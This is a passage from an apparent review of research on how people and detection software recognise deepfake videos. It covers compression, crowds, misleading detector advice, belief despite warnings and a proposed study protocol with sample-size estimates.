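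People flagged as fake only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had made by animating the first frame of a real video, nearly the same rate as for real clips, but they recognised 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine. A single detection rate for "AI video" would therefore hide large differences between generators.

Between Celeb-DF++ and DF26, people in the study lost about 43% of their sensitivity. The detectors that held up best lost about 60%, based on converting their AUCs to d′, and two of the nine fell below chance. The comparison is unfair to the detectors because they had trained only on face manipulations from 2019, but anyone who installs a detector and doesn't update it is in the same situation.

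### People and poor picture quality

Older experiments show that poor footage makes people less accurate too. In *FaceForensics* (2018), 14 participants judged images in which software had changed a person's expression, and they were correct about 50% of the time when the images were highly compressed.

In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) ran a larger version with 143 participants, mostly computer science students. Each saw 60 still frames for two, four or six seconds. They were right 72% of the time on uncompressed frames, 71% after light compression and 61% at a CRF of 40. If they favoured neither answer, the fall from 72% to 61% means they lost about half their sensitivity, much as viewers did in the MIT experiment with the same setting. The researchers' own detector clearly beat the participants even on strongly compressed images, but it had been trained on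 the same collection.

Postiglione and colleagues cite 2022 work by Prasad and colleagues among studies indicating that compression, noise in the transmission channel and viewing conditions strongly affect how well both people and software detect deepfakes.

In *Benchmarking Forensic Reliability*, Pasupuleti (2026) concludes that people handle compression better than software does. The study tested three old detectors on 150 FaceForensics++ clips at two levels of H.264 compression. At a CRF of 40, the detectors' accuracy was 66.7%, 50.7% and 36.0%, while the paper puts human accuracy at about 70%.

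Pasupuleti took the human figure from an experiment by Rössler and colleagues rather than measuring it. They reported 61% at that level of compression and about 70% only for higher-quality images. With the correct figure of 61%, the most accurate detector, XceptionNet, scores higher than people. But XceptionNet caught every fake while also flagging two thirds of the real clips, so it still isn't a good detector. The study also can't show whether people or software handle compression better, because the human figure comes from still frames and the software figures come from moving clips.

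Postiglione and colleagues offer better evidence, because they measured the picture quality of every clip that people and detectors judged. Detectors were less accurate on noisier clips in both collections, but people were less accurate on them only in DF40. In DF40, human accuracy rose from about 67% on the smallest faces to 87% on the largest, while detector accuracy rose only from 61% to 69%. These results suggest that noise is a bigger problem for software and that people need to see the face clearly. However, they are correlations, and all the quality measures together explained at most 14% of the differences in accuracy between clips.

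### Crowds and combined scores

If people and software fail on different clips, combining their judgments should improve detection. In *Deepfake detection*, Korshunov and Marcel (2020) found an early sign that they do, as detectors struggled with fakes that people found very easy to spot in a set of 120 DFDC videos.

Postiglione and colleagues averaged the judgments on each clip, giving more weight to people and detectors that had done well on other clips. They averaged the human and software results to get the hybrid score.

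| Judge | DF40 | CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Crowd of people | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Group of detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Combining several people's judgments helped a great deal in both collections, as majority verdicts did in the MIT experiment. A small crowd was enough on DF40, where clips had only about six human ratings on average. Adding software to the crowd helped on DF40, where the detectors as a group did nearly as well as the crowd, but not on the home videos, because the detectors provided little useful information there.

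The paper puts more emphasis on the finding that the combined scores had no catastrophic failures, which it defines as scores off by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging makes this likely even if the detectors can't tell real videos from fake ones. For example, if the crowd's score is off by 0.8 and the detectors give an uninformative 0.5, the combined score is off by 0.65, which no longer counts as catastrophic but still gives the wrong verdict.

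Postiglione and colleagues also stress that people and software never failed catastrophically on the same clip. But in DF40, the crowd failed this badly on 19 of about 1,000 clips and the detectors on one, so they would almost never have failed together even if their errors were unrelated. The improvement from 89.0% to 94.1% is stronger evidence that their errors offset each other.

### When software advice misleads people

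People often see the software's verdict before deciding whether a video is fake. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 50 DFDC clips and the model that had won the DFDC contest. Participants rated each clip, saw the model's estimate of the chance that it was fake, and could then change their answer.

Among the 304 people recruited for the study, accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. The model alone scored 80% on these clips, so participants would have done better by always accepting its classification. That wouldn't have been a safe rule, though, because the model was right on only 65% of the full set of 4,000 test clips.

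The danger of trusting the model was clearest with two deepfakes of political leaders, made with a technique that the model probably hadn't learned to recognise. It estimated a 2% chance that the Kim Jong-un video was fake and an 8% chance for the Vladimir Putin video. After participants saw these estimates, the share who recognised the Kim video as fake fell from 56% to 34%, and the share for the Putin video fell from 70% to 55%. Participants could have considered whether the leader speaks English or would say such a thing, but many gave up a correct answer because of the model's confident but wrong estimates.

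On the 40 DFDC clips that the model classified correctly, its advice raised people's accuracy by about 10 points. On the 10 where it was wrong or undecided, their accuracy fell by only about 3 points. With those figures, even advice that is right a quarter of the time would help on balance. But if wrong advice lowers accuracy as much as it did on the two clips of leaders, an average of 18.5 points, the software has to be right about 64% of the time to help on balance. The average detector was right only 54% of the time on the home videos. Two clips are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show why a detector that is often wrong shouldn't present its results as certain.

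Software could instead choose which clips people review. Suppose reviewers check the 1,013 alarms from the earlier example without seeing the detector's score, and are right about 78.4% of real and fake clips alike, as individuals were on the home videos. They would confirm about 11 of the 14 fakes but also 216 real videos, so about 5% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. A crowd that was right 92.8% of the time would confirm about 13 fakes and 72 real videos, raising that share to about 15%. These estimates assume that reviewers aren't fooled by the same real videos as the detector and don't become reluctant to say "fake" when they see so few fakes. Reviewers would also never see the 86 fakes that the detector didn't flag.

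Only about a quarter of viewers called the animated LTX 2.3 clips fake, so a majority vote would accept most of them as real, even with more viewers. Yet three of the nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.84 on those clips. Most people recognised the Grok Imagine clips as fake, but eight of the nine detectors had AUCs below 0.5 on them.

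## Unwarned viewers, belief and action

Nearly all the people in the experiments so far knew they were looking for fakes. Most people watching a video at home aren't looking for fakes, and a deepfake can influence them whether or not they spot it. A viewer may notice something odd about a clip, judge it fake, believe its message or act on it, and none of these responses guarantees the next.

Experiments have found versions of three reactions: a viewer notices that a speaker's lips lag behind the voice but blames a poor connection, someone who knows that a filmed confession is fake still thinks the speaker is guilty, and someone who doubts a picture shares it anyway.

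### What unwarned viewers notice

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed UK adults a one-minute interview with the actor Tom Cruise to familiarise them with his face and voice, then five videos of him. One group of 361 saw only real videos. For another 354 people, a deepfake by the visual effects artist Chris Ume replaced one of the real videos and was shown fourth. The researchers warned neither group, and afterwards asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary.

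Among those who saw only real videos, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake. The paper's regression estimates the gap at 2.2 points instead of 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points lower to 5 points higher for those who saw the deepfake. The deepfake clearly didn't cause widespread suspicion, but it could have made one viewer in twenty suspicious without the experiment detecting it.

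A single yes-or-no question about all five videos can also fail to show that some people noticed the deepfake, because those who also found another video odd would have said yes anyway. When asked which video seemed odd, both groups most often named the second one, which was real. The deepfake was the next most common choice in the group that saw it.

People who had already heard of deepfakes were 11.6 points more likely to report something odd, and younger people also reported more. But neither group was significantly better at noticing the deepfake. They seem to have had a lower threshold for calling something odd.

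Another 365 people saw the deepfake and the same four real videos, but first read an explanation of deepfakes and a warning that at least one of the five was fake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake without also picking a real video.

The hit rate could be anywhere from that 21.6% to about 67%, because another 45% of the group named more than one video, and Lewis and colleagues counted all of them as wrong, even if their choices included the deepfake. Among people who named only one video, 39.3% were right, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. The scoring was also demanding. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who is right about 65% of individual videos would classify five in a row correctly only 11.6% of the time.

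They conclude that most people can't find the flaws themselves, even after a warning. However, the experiment can't show how much the warning helped, because the warned and unwarned groups answered different questions. It also used only one deepfake, a polished face swap of a very famous man.

### How the question changes the answer

Viewers who expect to be asked "is this fake?" will probably inspect the skin and lips instead of following what the speaker says. The question also gives them a ready explanation for anything odd and a reason to think fakes are common. Lewis and colleagues' warning implied that at least 20% of the videos were fake, far more than in most feeds. The prevalence of fakes can change how readily people say "fake", which may be one reason so many participants called real videos fake.

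Asking viewers whether a video was altered only after they have watched it doesn't affect how they watch, but the question may still create doubt. In the experiments by Wegmann and colleagues, between 10% and 14% of people who had watched an unaltered video said it was digitally altered, and another 36% to 43% didn't know. The question also works only once per person, because anyone who has answered it is no longer an unwarned viewer.

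Lewis and colleagues asked a vaguer question that did not mention fakes, but the answers are harder to interpret. A third of viewers found something out of the ordinary in real videos, and they may have meant a strange remark or an awkward laugh.

### The text around an image

In *The Impact of Contextual Information in Social Media Posts*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Heikkilä (2026) tested how a post's caption, comments and account details affect people's judgments of its image. Seventy-three cybersecurity students judged ten real and ten AI-generated images. They saw each image three times in a row: alone, in a mock social media post, and in the same post with a label giving its purpose, such as "Humor" or "News". Half of the posts had trustworthy text and account details, and half had suspicious ones.

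The students were right 65.1% of the time when they saw the images alone and 60.8% when they saw them in posts. Suspicious text raised accuracy on fakes and lowered it on real images, as would happen if it made students more likely to answer "fake" regardless of the image. Neither trustworthy text nor the labels made a significant difference. The students were more confident when they saw the images in posts, although they were less accurate.

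The text had little chance of helping overall, because Heikkilä gave suspicious text to as many real images as fake ones. Its ecological validity, in Brunswik's original sense, was zero. The thesis suggests that people rely on the text, but not that they are wrong to do so. Relying on it is sensible if suspicious captions accompany fakes more often than real images in an actual feed, at least until forgers write better captions.

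Another possible explanation is that a second look at a blurry picture made students more willing to call it fake, and would have done so even without the text. Heikkilä deliberately chose low-resolution images for the suspicious posts and sharper ones for the trustworthy posts, and students always saw the image alone first.

Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025) found in *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* that cheapfakes could mislead people when other users endorsed them. Cheapfakes are misleading videos made without AI, for example by cutting or relabelling real footage.

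### Flawed videos, credibility and learning

Wegmann and colleagues studied credibility and learning in three experiments. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. US adults each watched one version of a video in which an unknown actor explained viruses, then rated how accurate, authentic and believable the message was on a scale from 1 to 7.

The first experiment, with 333 people, compared two minutes of the original with a version that had a ghostly double image. The second, with 355 people, used the full seven-and-a-half-minute video and tested a fainter double image, an echo on the voice, and a one-second sound delay. In the third, 365 people saw either the original or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, or both.

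| Experiment | Version | Said it was altered | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Original | 14% | 36% |
| First | Double image | 74% | 19% |
| Second | Original | 10% | 43% |
| Second | Echo on the voice | 23% | 33% |
| Second | Sound one second late | 41% | 37% |
| Second | Fainter double image | 63% | 23% |
| Third | Original | 14% | 39% |
| Third | Synthetic voice | 32% | 38% |
| Third | Synthetic face | 42% | 31% |
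| Third | Synthetic face and voice | 54% | 28% |

Only 41% of the people who experienced a one-second delay said that the video was altered. A delay that long is hard to miss over seven minutes, so the others presumably noticed it and thought it was a technical fault.

The flaws had small effects on credibility. Wegmann and colleagues report effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations, each of which is the chance that a random viewer of one version gives a higher rating than a random viewer of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. A value of 0 means no difference.

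In the first experiment, the double image lowered average credibility from 6.2 to 5.8. The paper gives an effect size of 0.50 for this and 0.18 for how easy the video was to process, but the two figures are probably swapped, because ease of processing fell much more sharply, from 86.7 to 57.2 out of 100.

In the second experiment, viewers found the message less credible with the double image (5.87) or late sound (5.81) than with the echo (6.22), with effect sizes of 0.24 and 0.25. None of the three versions differed significantly from the original. In the third experiment, the synthetic face and voice together lowered credibility from 6.18 to 5.64, an effect size of 0.24. Neither the face alone nor the voice alone lowered it significantly.

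One group gave the video's message an average of 5.64 out of 7, even though 54% of its viewers said that the video was altered. The second and third experiments also tested people's knowledge of viruses before and after the video. Viewers learned about as much from the flawed and synthetic versions as from the original, probably because all the relevant information was in the soundtrack, which remained easy to understand.

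Wegmann and colleagues expected flaws to reduce credibility by making a video harder to process. The third experiment counts against this, because credibility fell while ease of processing did not. Suspicion is a more likely cause, since people who thought the video was altered also found it less credible (a correlation of −0.40). However, that correlation accounts for only 16% of the variation in ratings, and some people may have become suspicious because they doubted the message.

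The message about measles was also true and uncontroversial, so learning from the synthetic presenter is different from believing a false claim. Viewers might be less forgiving of a flawed video that makes a surprising claim.

### Believing a video known to be fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people disregard a video once they know it is fake. In their first two experiments, participants watched a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admit to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which background noise hid the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

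In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those who read the warning and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore reduced the video's influence by about 63%.

People who didn't accept the warning accounted for only some of the remaining influence. Among the 52 people in the first experiment who agreed that the video was fake, 54% still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The figure was 45% of 47 people in the second experiment and 50% of 30 people in the third, which used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Only 10% to 12% of the control groups judged Carter guilty because of the video.

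These groups were small and apparently included people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was fake. Someone who thinks a confession may be fake can reasonably think the speaker may be guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that a fictional deepfake of a fictional person is confusing evidence. Participants may have treated the confession as part of the story, although nobody suggested this in their written explanation.

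If the results do apply elsewhere, better detection would reduce belief by less than the gain in detection. Suppose that 87.5% of people who miss a fake believe its message, as do 50% of those who spot it, roughly as in the third experiment. Raising the share who spot the fake from 20% to 60% would lower the share who believe the message from 80% to 65%.

Viewers' beliefs can also change without any change in whether they think a video is fake. In the second experiment, a general warning that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.73, but it didn't make people think the video was more likely to be fake. A detection test would not have shown this effect. The warning also lowered guilt ratings for the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49, so it made people discount genuine evidence too.

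Spearing, Norgard and colleagues found a similar separation in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 UK adults (*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, 2026). Participants watched a deepfake of a witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning lowered guilt ratings, but they remained higher than those of people who hadn't seen the video.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction lowered guilt ratings more than the warning did, but did not affect whether people thought the video was fake. Together, the unflattering introduction and the warning reduced the deepfake's influence by only about half.

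Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, avoided the problem of fictional people by using Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They showed 802 Austrians a Facebook post with one of four videos. One was genuine, and the other three supported a false claim that she mainly welcomes Christian refugees. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

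| Video | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine with a false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Viewers rated the deepfake the least credible of the four, yet those who saw it believed the false claim significantly more than those who saw the genuine video. They also thought less of von der Leyen. These changes were only about half a point, and three related false beliefs didn't change significantly. The paper gives the deepfake's credibility score as 2.37, but its confidence intervals and overall average both imply 2.73.

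These averages don't show that the same people doubted the deepfake and believed its claim. A minority who found the video convincing could have raised average belief in the claim while everyone else dismissed it. Clark and Lewandowsky's separate analysis of people who accepted that the video was fake is stronger evidence, despite its small groups.

The damage a deepfake does to a reputation may not last. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports experiments with over 3,000 Americans and Dutch people in 2021. Deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma lowered opinions of both, although viewers largely doubted the videos. Fact-checks increased the doubt but did not repair the reputations. The harm had mostly faded by the end of the week.

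### Sharing, voting and paying

A change in belief doesn't necessarily change what people do. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that "AI-Generated" labels lowered people's belief in posts but hardly affected their willingness to share them. In the first experiment, the label lowered willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08. Three labels that didn't mention AI did reduce willingness to share.

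People who share a picture as a joke or to express a view may not care whether it is real. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive deepfakes make up only a fraction of political ones. Sharing is therefore poor evidence that a deepfake has deceived someone, though it is a good measure of how far the deepfake may spread.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals on 443 people. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, the researchers asked participants whether they remembered each event and what they thought of the Irish politicians involved. The deepfakes created false memories and in some cases lowered reported voting intention by up to 20%. But they weren't consistently more effective than plain text, so much of the effect may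 have come from the accusation itself. An experiment on belief needs a text version to separate the effect of the deepfake from that of the accusation.

In a phone scam, the outcome that matters is whether the victim pays. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI voices deliver the same scam scripts, and listeners say whether each voice is human. A listener could correctly identify a scammer's voice as human and still send money, or mistake an AI voice for a person and still hang up because the request sounds suspicious.

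*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) comes closer to measuring action. Participants watched a simulated scam call in stages, and after each stage they said whether they thought it was a scam and how suspicious or anxious they felt. The experiment also examined how AI alerts affected their intention to end the call. However, they watched in a conference room with none of their own money at stake.

Real-world losses also depend on what checks are required before a payment is made. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* cites a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated the voice of a German company's chief executive and persuaded the head of its UK subsidiary to transfer $243,000. A rule requiring a call back to a known number might have prevented the transfer even if the victim found the voice entirely convincing.

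### Which outcome suits which use

Detection is much easier to measure than belief. Researchers know which clips are fake, so they can mark every answer right or wrong, and one participant can judge 100 clips. To measure a clip's effect on belief, they need a comparison group that hasn't seen it, and each participant can usually see only one version. Spearing and colleagues calculated that they needed 250 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a small interaction between the warning and the witness's accent.

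Detection is the outcome that matters for fact-checking, identity checks and enforcing bans on deepfakes. An identity check has to establish whether the face on the screen belongs to a real applicant, and this doesn't depend on anyone believing a message. A moderator enforcing a ban has to decide whether a post contains a deepfake. For other uses, a detection rate is at best a partial guide.

| Use | Most relevant outcome |
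|---|---|
| Identity checks | Fakes caught and real applicants wrongly rejected |
| Moderation of reported posts | Fakes caught and real posts wrongly removed |
| Deciding whether a court should admit a recording | Fakes caught and genuine recordings wrongly excluded |
| Labels and public warnings | Belief in both real and fake posts, and sharing |
| Political deepfakes | Belief, opinion of the politician and voting intention, both immediately and weeks later |
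| Payment fraud | Whether people pay, refuse or check first |

Courts may need to consider how a deepfake affects jurors' beliefs as well as whether it can be detected. If jurors react as Clark and Lewandowsky's participants did, telling them to ignore a fake confession they have seen may not remove its influence. But jurors would also hear other evidence about the defendant, while those participants had little besides the video.

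## A realistic evaluation protocol

A research group could test detection, belief and behaviour in one study, using the same people and files. Most of the methods already exist in separate fields. Psychologists test distracted viewers, communication researchers build imitation feeds, and engineers measure how platforms process uploads. The table shows how one design could combine these methods, and which parts are established and which are proposed.

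| Step | Established practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Target situation | Naming the people, device and setting | Naming the decision that the results should inform |
| Clips | Matching real and fake clips | Many recent generators, with no sorting by difficulty |
| Files | Imitating platform compression to test software | Showing people the same processed files |
| Device | Random assignment, in other fields | Random assignment for synthetic media |
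| Feed | Imitation feeds that log behaviour | One fake in a feed of 50 posts |
| Questions | Open questions before direct ones | A full detection test afterwards for the same people |
| Conditions | Time limits, second tasks, early and late answers | Late-evening sessions, and crossing two conditions |
| Detectors | Thresholds fixed in advance | Scoring both the clean and the processed copies |
| Analysis | Mixed-effects signal detection | A minimum reporting table |

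### The target situation

Suppose a platform wants to know whether it can rely on users to report deepfakes in its short-video feed. The target situation is adults scrolling through muted clips in the evening, mostly on phones, with no warning about deepfakes. The main outcome is whether they report a fake. A bank that checks customers' faces by video call would need to test trained staff on large monitors, with different fakes.

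Data on circulating clips can guide the choice of length and resolution. In the political database that Lin and colleagues used, about three quarters of the videos were under a minute long, and most had a resolution below 720p. Ten-second clips delivered at 720p or less would suit the example.

Josephs and colleagues accepted only people who had completed more than 500 tasks on a research website, with an approval rate of at least 95%. These people are probably more careful than the average user of a video feed, so a study of ordinary users should not set this requirement.

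### Current fakes and matched real clips

The example study uses 200 fakes and 200 real clips. Researchers at Microsoft and Northwestern University argue that a test set should contain small samples from as many generators as possible, according to Biometric Update's *New Microsoft benchmark for evaluating deepfake detection prioritizes breadth*. To follow that advice, the study could use 20 fakes from each of ten generators from the past year.

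Researchers should pair each fake with a real clip that has a similar speaker, setting and length, and no participant should see both. Researchers should film or license the real clips so that they know the clips are genuine and have the original files.

Liu and colleagues took further steps to hide which of their videos were fake. They sped up or slowed down 40% of all videos at random, because converting clips to a common frame rate had changed their apparent speed. They also cropped 30%, since generated scenes often go wrong at the edges. In a test on people, though, odd speeds could make real clips look fake, and cropping removes flaws that viewers would see in a feed. It is better to match speed and framing when making the clips.

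Researchers also shouldn't discard fakes for being too easy or too hard to detect. Josephs and colleagues did so, but for a narrower purpose. A forger would usually make several attempts and post the best one, so the person making each fake could make four versions and choose the best.

Fakes that have circulated online are more realistic than purpose-made ones, but researchers rarely have the original file and so can't make a clean copy for comparison. Their labels also need checking. Lin and colleagues used only items that journalists or fact-checkers had verified, and had both professional annotators and subject experts label them. Testing a separate block of about 20 circulated fakes would show whether results on the purpose-made fakes also hold for them.

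### The same processing for every clip

All clips, real and fake, then go through the same simulated platform processing. Montibeller and colleagues can estimate a platform's settings from fewer than 50 uploads per resolution. Anyone copying their method should search beyond the constant rate factors they tried, which ran from 21 to 50, because Liu and colleagues measured a setting of 10 on Instagram, which uses a newer codec.

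The study keeps three copies of each clip: the original, one encoded once, and one encoded five times. In the feed, people see the copy encoded once, as most users of a platform would. The detection test uses the copy encoded five times, because a single light encoding may affect accuracy too little to measure. In the FaceForensics++ experiment, light compression lowered people's accuracy by only 1 percentage point. Detecting a loss that small would take about 64 times as many people as detecting an 8-point loss.

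Detectors score all three copies, which would show how much performance they lose after the first encoding and how much more after the next four.

The group should host the files itself and turn off adaptive streaming, which lowers picture quality when a connection is slow. Otherwise it can't be sure which version of a video a participant saw.

### Phone or computer

The researchers recruit people who own both a phone and a computer, then randomly assign each person to one of the two devices. The software can check the device and block anyone using the wrong one. If people drop out because they dislike their assigned device, the two groups may no longer be comparable, so the researchers should report how many left each group.

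The feed must also feel natural on both devices. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes a study in which people browsed TikTok on Mac laptops because the researchers couldn't modify the phone app. Some participants found the format unfamiliar and thought it had affected their engagement. If computer users in a deepfake study had the same problem, this could hide a disadvantage of phones. A short practice feed would help, as would asking people which device they normally use for such videos.

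### A feed with one fake

Each participant first scrolls through 50 posts. For half of the participants, one post is fake. The other half see its real counterpart in the same position, with the same caption, account name and number of likes. The number of likes must match because people use it as evidence. *Yourfeed* (2022), which presents a feed simulator, cites a game in which seeing such figures made players more vulnerable to misinformation.

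Several existing simulators could provide the feed. Butler, Lamont and colleagues (2023), in *The (Mis)Information Game*, present a free one that researchers can configure with a spreadsheet. It records how long each post is visible, but it shows only text, still images and animated GIFs, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that it is not much like TikTok or YouTube. They point to another tool that accepts video. Jagayat, Pun and Choma, in *Mock Social Media Website Tool*, describe that tool as giving researchers full control of the posts. *DICE* (2026) provides a scrollable feed and also records viewing time for each post.

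*Outer Limits* (2026) instead places researchers' content inside the real Old Reddit interface. This should feel more familiar to Reddit users, but it doesn't suit a study of short video.

A test feed can be realistic in other ways and still contain an unrealistic share of deepfakes. In *Collab* (2026), participants used a simulated platform for seven days, but half of its 240 videos were deepfakes.

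Instructions can also make a test less realistic. Butler and colleagues told some participants to gain as many followers as possible and others to behave as they normally would. Those told to gain followers shared an average of 2.1 of the 10 false posts, compared with 1.2 for the others, although the two groups' beliefs hardly differed. Participants in the example study should therefore be told only to use the feed as usual.

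Many participants will barely look at the fake. *Fleeting Attention While Scrolling* analysed more than 42,000 image views on an Instagram-like platform and found that most posts held people's attention for less than a second. Video may hold attention longer. Researchers shouldn't exclude people who scroll past quickly, because quick scrolling is part of what they want to measure. The feed records how long participants view each post, and the later detection test controls viewing time.

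### Reactions first, judgments afterwards

The order of questions matters because each one gives away more about the study:

1. The software records viewing time, replays, likes, shares and reports.
2. Participants say whether anything in the feed seemed out of the ordinary, which post it was and why.
3. They rate several claims, including the claim in the fake or its real partner.
4. They learn that some videos online are fake and take a detection test with new clips.

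Lewis and colleagues used a similar open question and also asked for a short explanation. Raters who don't know which participants saw a fake should judge whether each explanation shows that the participant noticed a flaw. "His mouth didn't match the words" would count, while "he was rude" would not.

For the belief question, another group should read the fake's claim as plain text, to separate the deepfake's effect from the claim's.

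In the detection test, participants rate each clip on a six-point scale from "definitely real" to "definitely fake". These ratings let researchers check the equal-width assumption behind d′. Participants get no feedback on their answers, since social media feeds don't provide any.

### One change at a time, then two together

Each participant judges 100 new clips in one of seven arms. The clean control arm resembles a standard laboratory test. Five other arms each change one condition, so if their results differ from the control's, that change is the likely cause.

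| Arm | Files | Share of fakes | Other change | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | Original | 50% | None | 152 |
| Processed files | Encoded five times | 50% | None | 152 |
| Rare fakes | Original | 20% | None | 152 |
| Processed files and rare fakes | Encoded five times | 20% | None | 152 |
| Short look | Original | 50% | Clips vanish after two seconds | 76 |
| Second task | Original | 50% | Participants count spoken odd digits | 76 |
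| Late evening | Original | 50% | The test starts at the participant's usual bedtime | 76 |

Half of the people in each arm use phones and half use computers, so the study can estimate the effect of the device from all 836 people. The digits are spoken so that nothing covers the picture. All arms except "Late evening" run during the day.

A late session makes participants sleepier without the risks of keeping them awake all night. They can rate their sleepiness on the nine-point Karolinska scale, but should also take a short reaction-time test, since poor sleepers in face-matching studies seemed unaware that they were doing worse. Testing the effect of a lost night's sleep would require a separate laboratory study.

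Because the clips appear in random order, researchers can test the effect of time on task without a separate arm by comparing the first 20 answers with the last 20. However, 100 clips take only about 15 minutes, which is enough to reveal an early drift in the criterion but not the effects of a moderator's shift. To measure those effects, another group could judge clips for several hours, with some participants getting breaks and others learning which known fakes they had missed.

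The first four arms test whether losses from different conditions add together. Josephs and colleagues found that heavy compression lowered d′ by about 0.55 and that rare fakes raised c by about 0.46. If these changes add together, people facing both conditions would catch about 46% of fakes.

They might do much worse, catching only about 30% of fakes, if rarity raised the criterion more for viewers with weaker evidence, as the accuracy rule implies. The four arms could easily distinguish these two outcomes.

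### The detectors' turn

The detectors score the exact files that people saw. Their operators choose thresholds beforehand, using a separate set of clips processed the same way. If an operator aims for 1% false alarms and the detector flags 4% of real clips in the test, the researchers should report the 4% rate and not adjust the threshold.

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag only about two of 200 real clips, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Researchers can run software on more clips than people could watch without tiring, so they can test it on another 5,000 real clips. If it flagged 1% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7% to 1.3%.

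People typically have much higher false-alarm rates than this, so comparing their hit rate directly with the detector's is misleading. It is fairer to compare the two hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. If people catch 73% of fakes and wrongly flag 28% of real clips, that 73% should be compared with the share of fakes the detector catches when it also flags 28% of real clips.

Commercial detectors can change without notice, so the group should record the version and date, and resubmit some files at the end of the study.

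### How many people it takes

Josephs and colleagues based their sample size on the number of viewers per clip. In a pilot study, a clip's average score stabilized at about six viewers. They doubled that number and rounded up to 15. This method gives a reliable score for each clip, but comparing arms requires a different calculation.

Suppose the hit rate falls from 73% to 65%, roughly the loss from a two-second look in their experiment. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. If every judgment is independent, the number of fake-clip judgments per arm is

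n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.73 and p₂ = 0.65, this gives 7.85 × 0.425 / 0.0064, or about 520.

Judgments from the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task or say "fake" more readily. If each person judges m fakes and the correlation between two of those judgments is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

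1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 fakes per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the arm needs about 1,510 judgments, or 76 people. A pilot study should check the assumed correlation, because a value of 0.05 would require 51 people and 0.2 would require 125.

| Clips per person | Fakes among them | People per arm | Clip views per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 62 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 20 | 76 | 7,600 |
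| 100 | 2 | 287 | 28,700 |
| 50 | 1 | about 520 | about 26,000 |

A study in which one post in 50 is fake needs nearly seven times as many people as a study that shows each person 20 fakes. If only one post in 1,000 were fake, a study with 50 posts per person would need about 10,400 people in each arm, and 9,880 of them would see no fakes.

This kind of realism is affordable online. Josephs and colleagues paid $11.25 an hour, and their baseline test of 100 clips took about 15 minutes. At that rate, with ten more minutes for consent and debriefing, testing 76 people on 100 clips each would cost about $360. Testing 520 people on 50 clips each, at the same pace and with the same extra time, would cost about $1,700. The difference in sample size matters much more when each participant is expensive. If an overnight sleep study cost $200 per person, 76 people would cost about $15,000 and 520 would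 cost $104,000.

Testing whether two losses add up takes more people because the researchers must compare one difference with another. Detecting an extra loss of 8 points takes twice as many people in each of the four arms, so the table of arms lists 152. Detecting an extra loss of 4 points would take about 608 per arm.

The feed stage determines how many people the whole study needs. In the experiment by Lewis and colleagues, about a third of viewers reported something odd even when every video was real. Detecting a rise in that share from 33% to 41% takes about 570 people with a fake in their feed and 570 without. The detection test needs only 836 people, so about 300 of these 1,140 could drop out between the stages. Paying all 1,140 for half an hour each would cost about $6,400. These figures exclude the text-only group for the belief question.

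If half of the participants scroll past the fake before they can notice anything, its average effect will be half as large, and the feed stage will need roughly four times as many people. A pilot study should therefore measure viewing times before the researchers choose a sample size.

Adding participants can't make up for using too few fakes. Suppose the average loss from compression is 8 points but varies between fakes with a standard deviation of 10. The chance of detecting the average loss then falls from 80% to about 60% if the whole study uses only 20 different fakes, but only to about 78% if it uses 200.

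### Analysis

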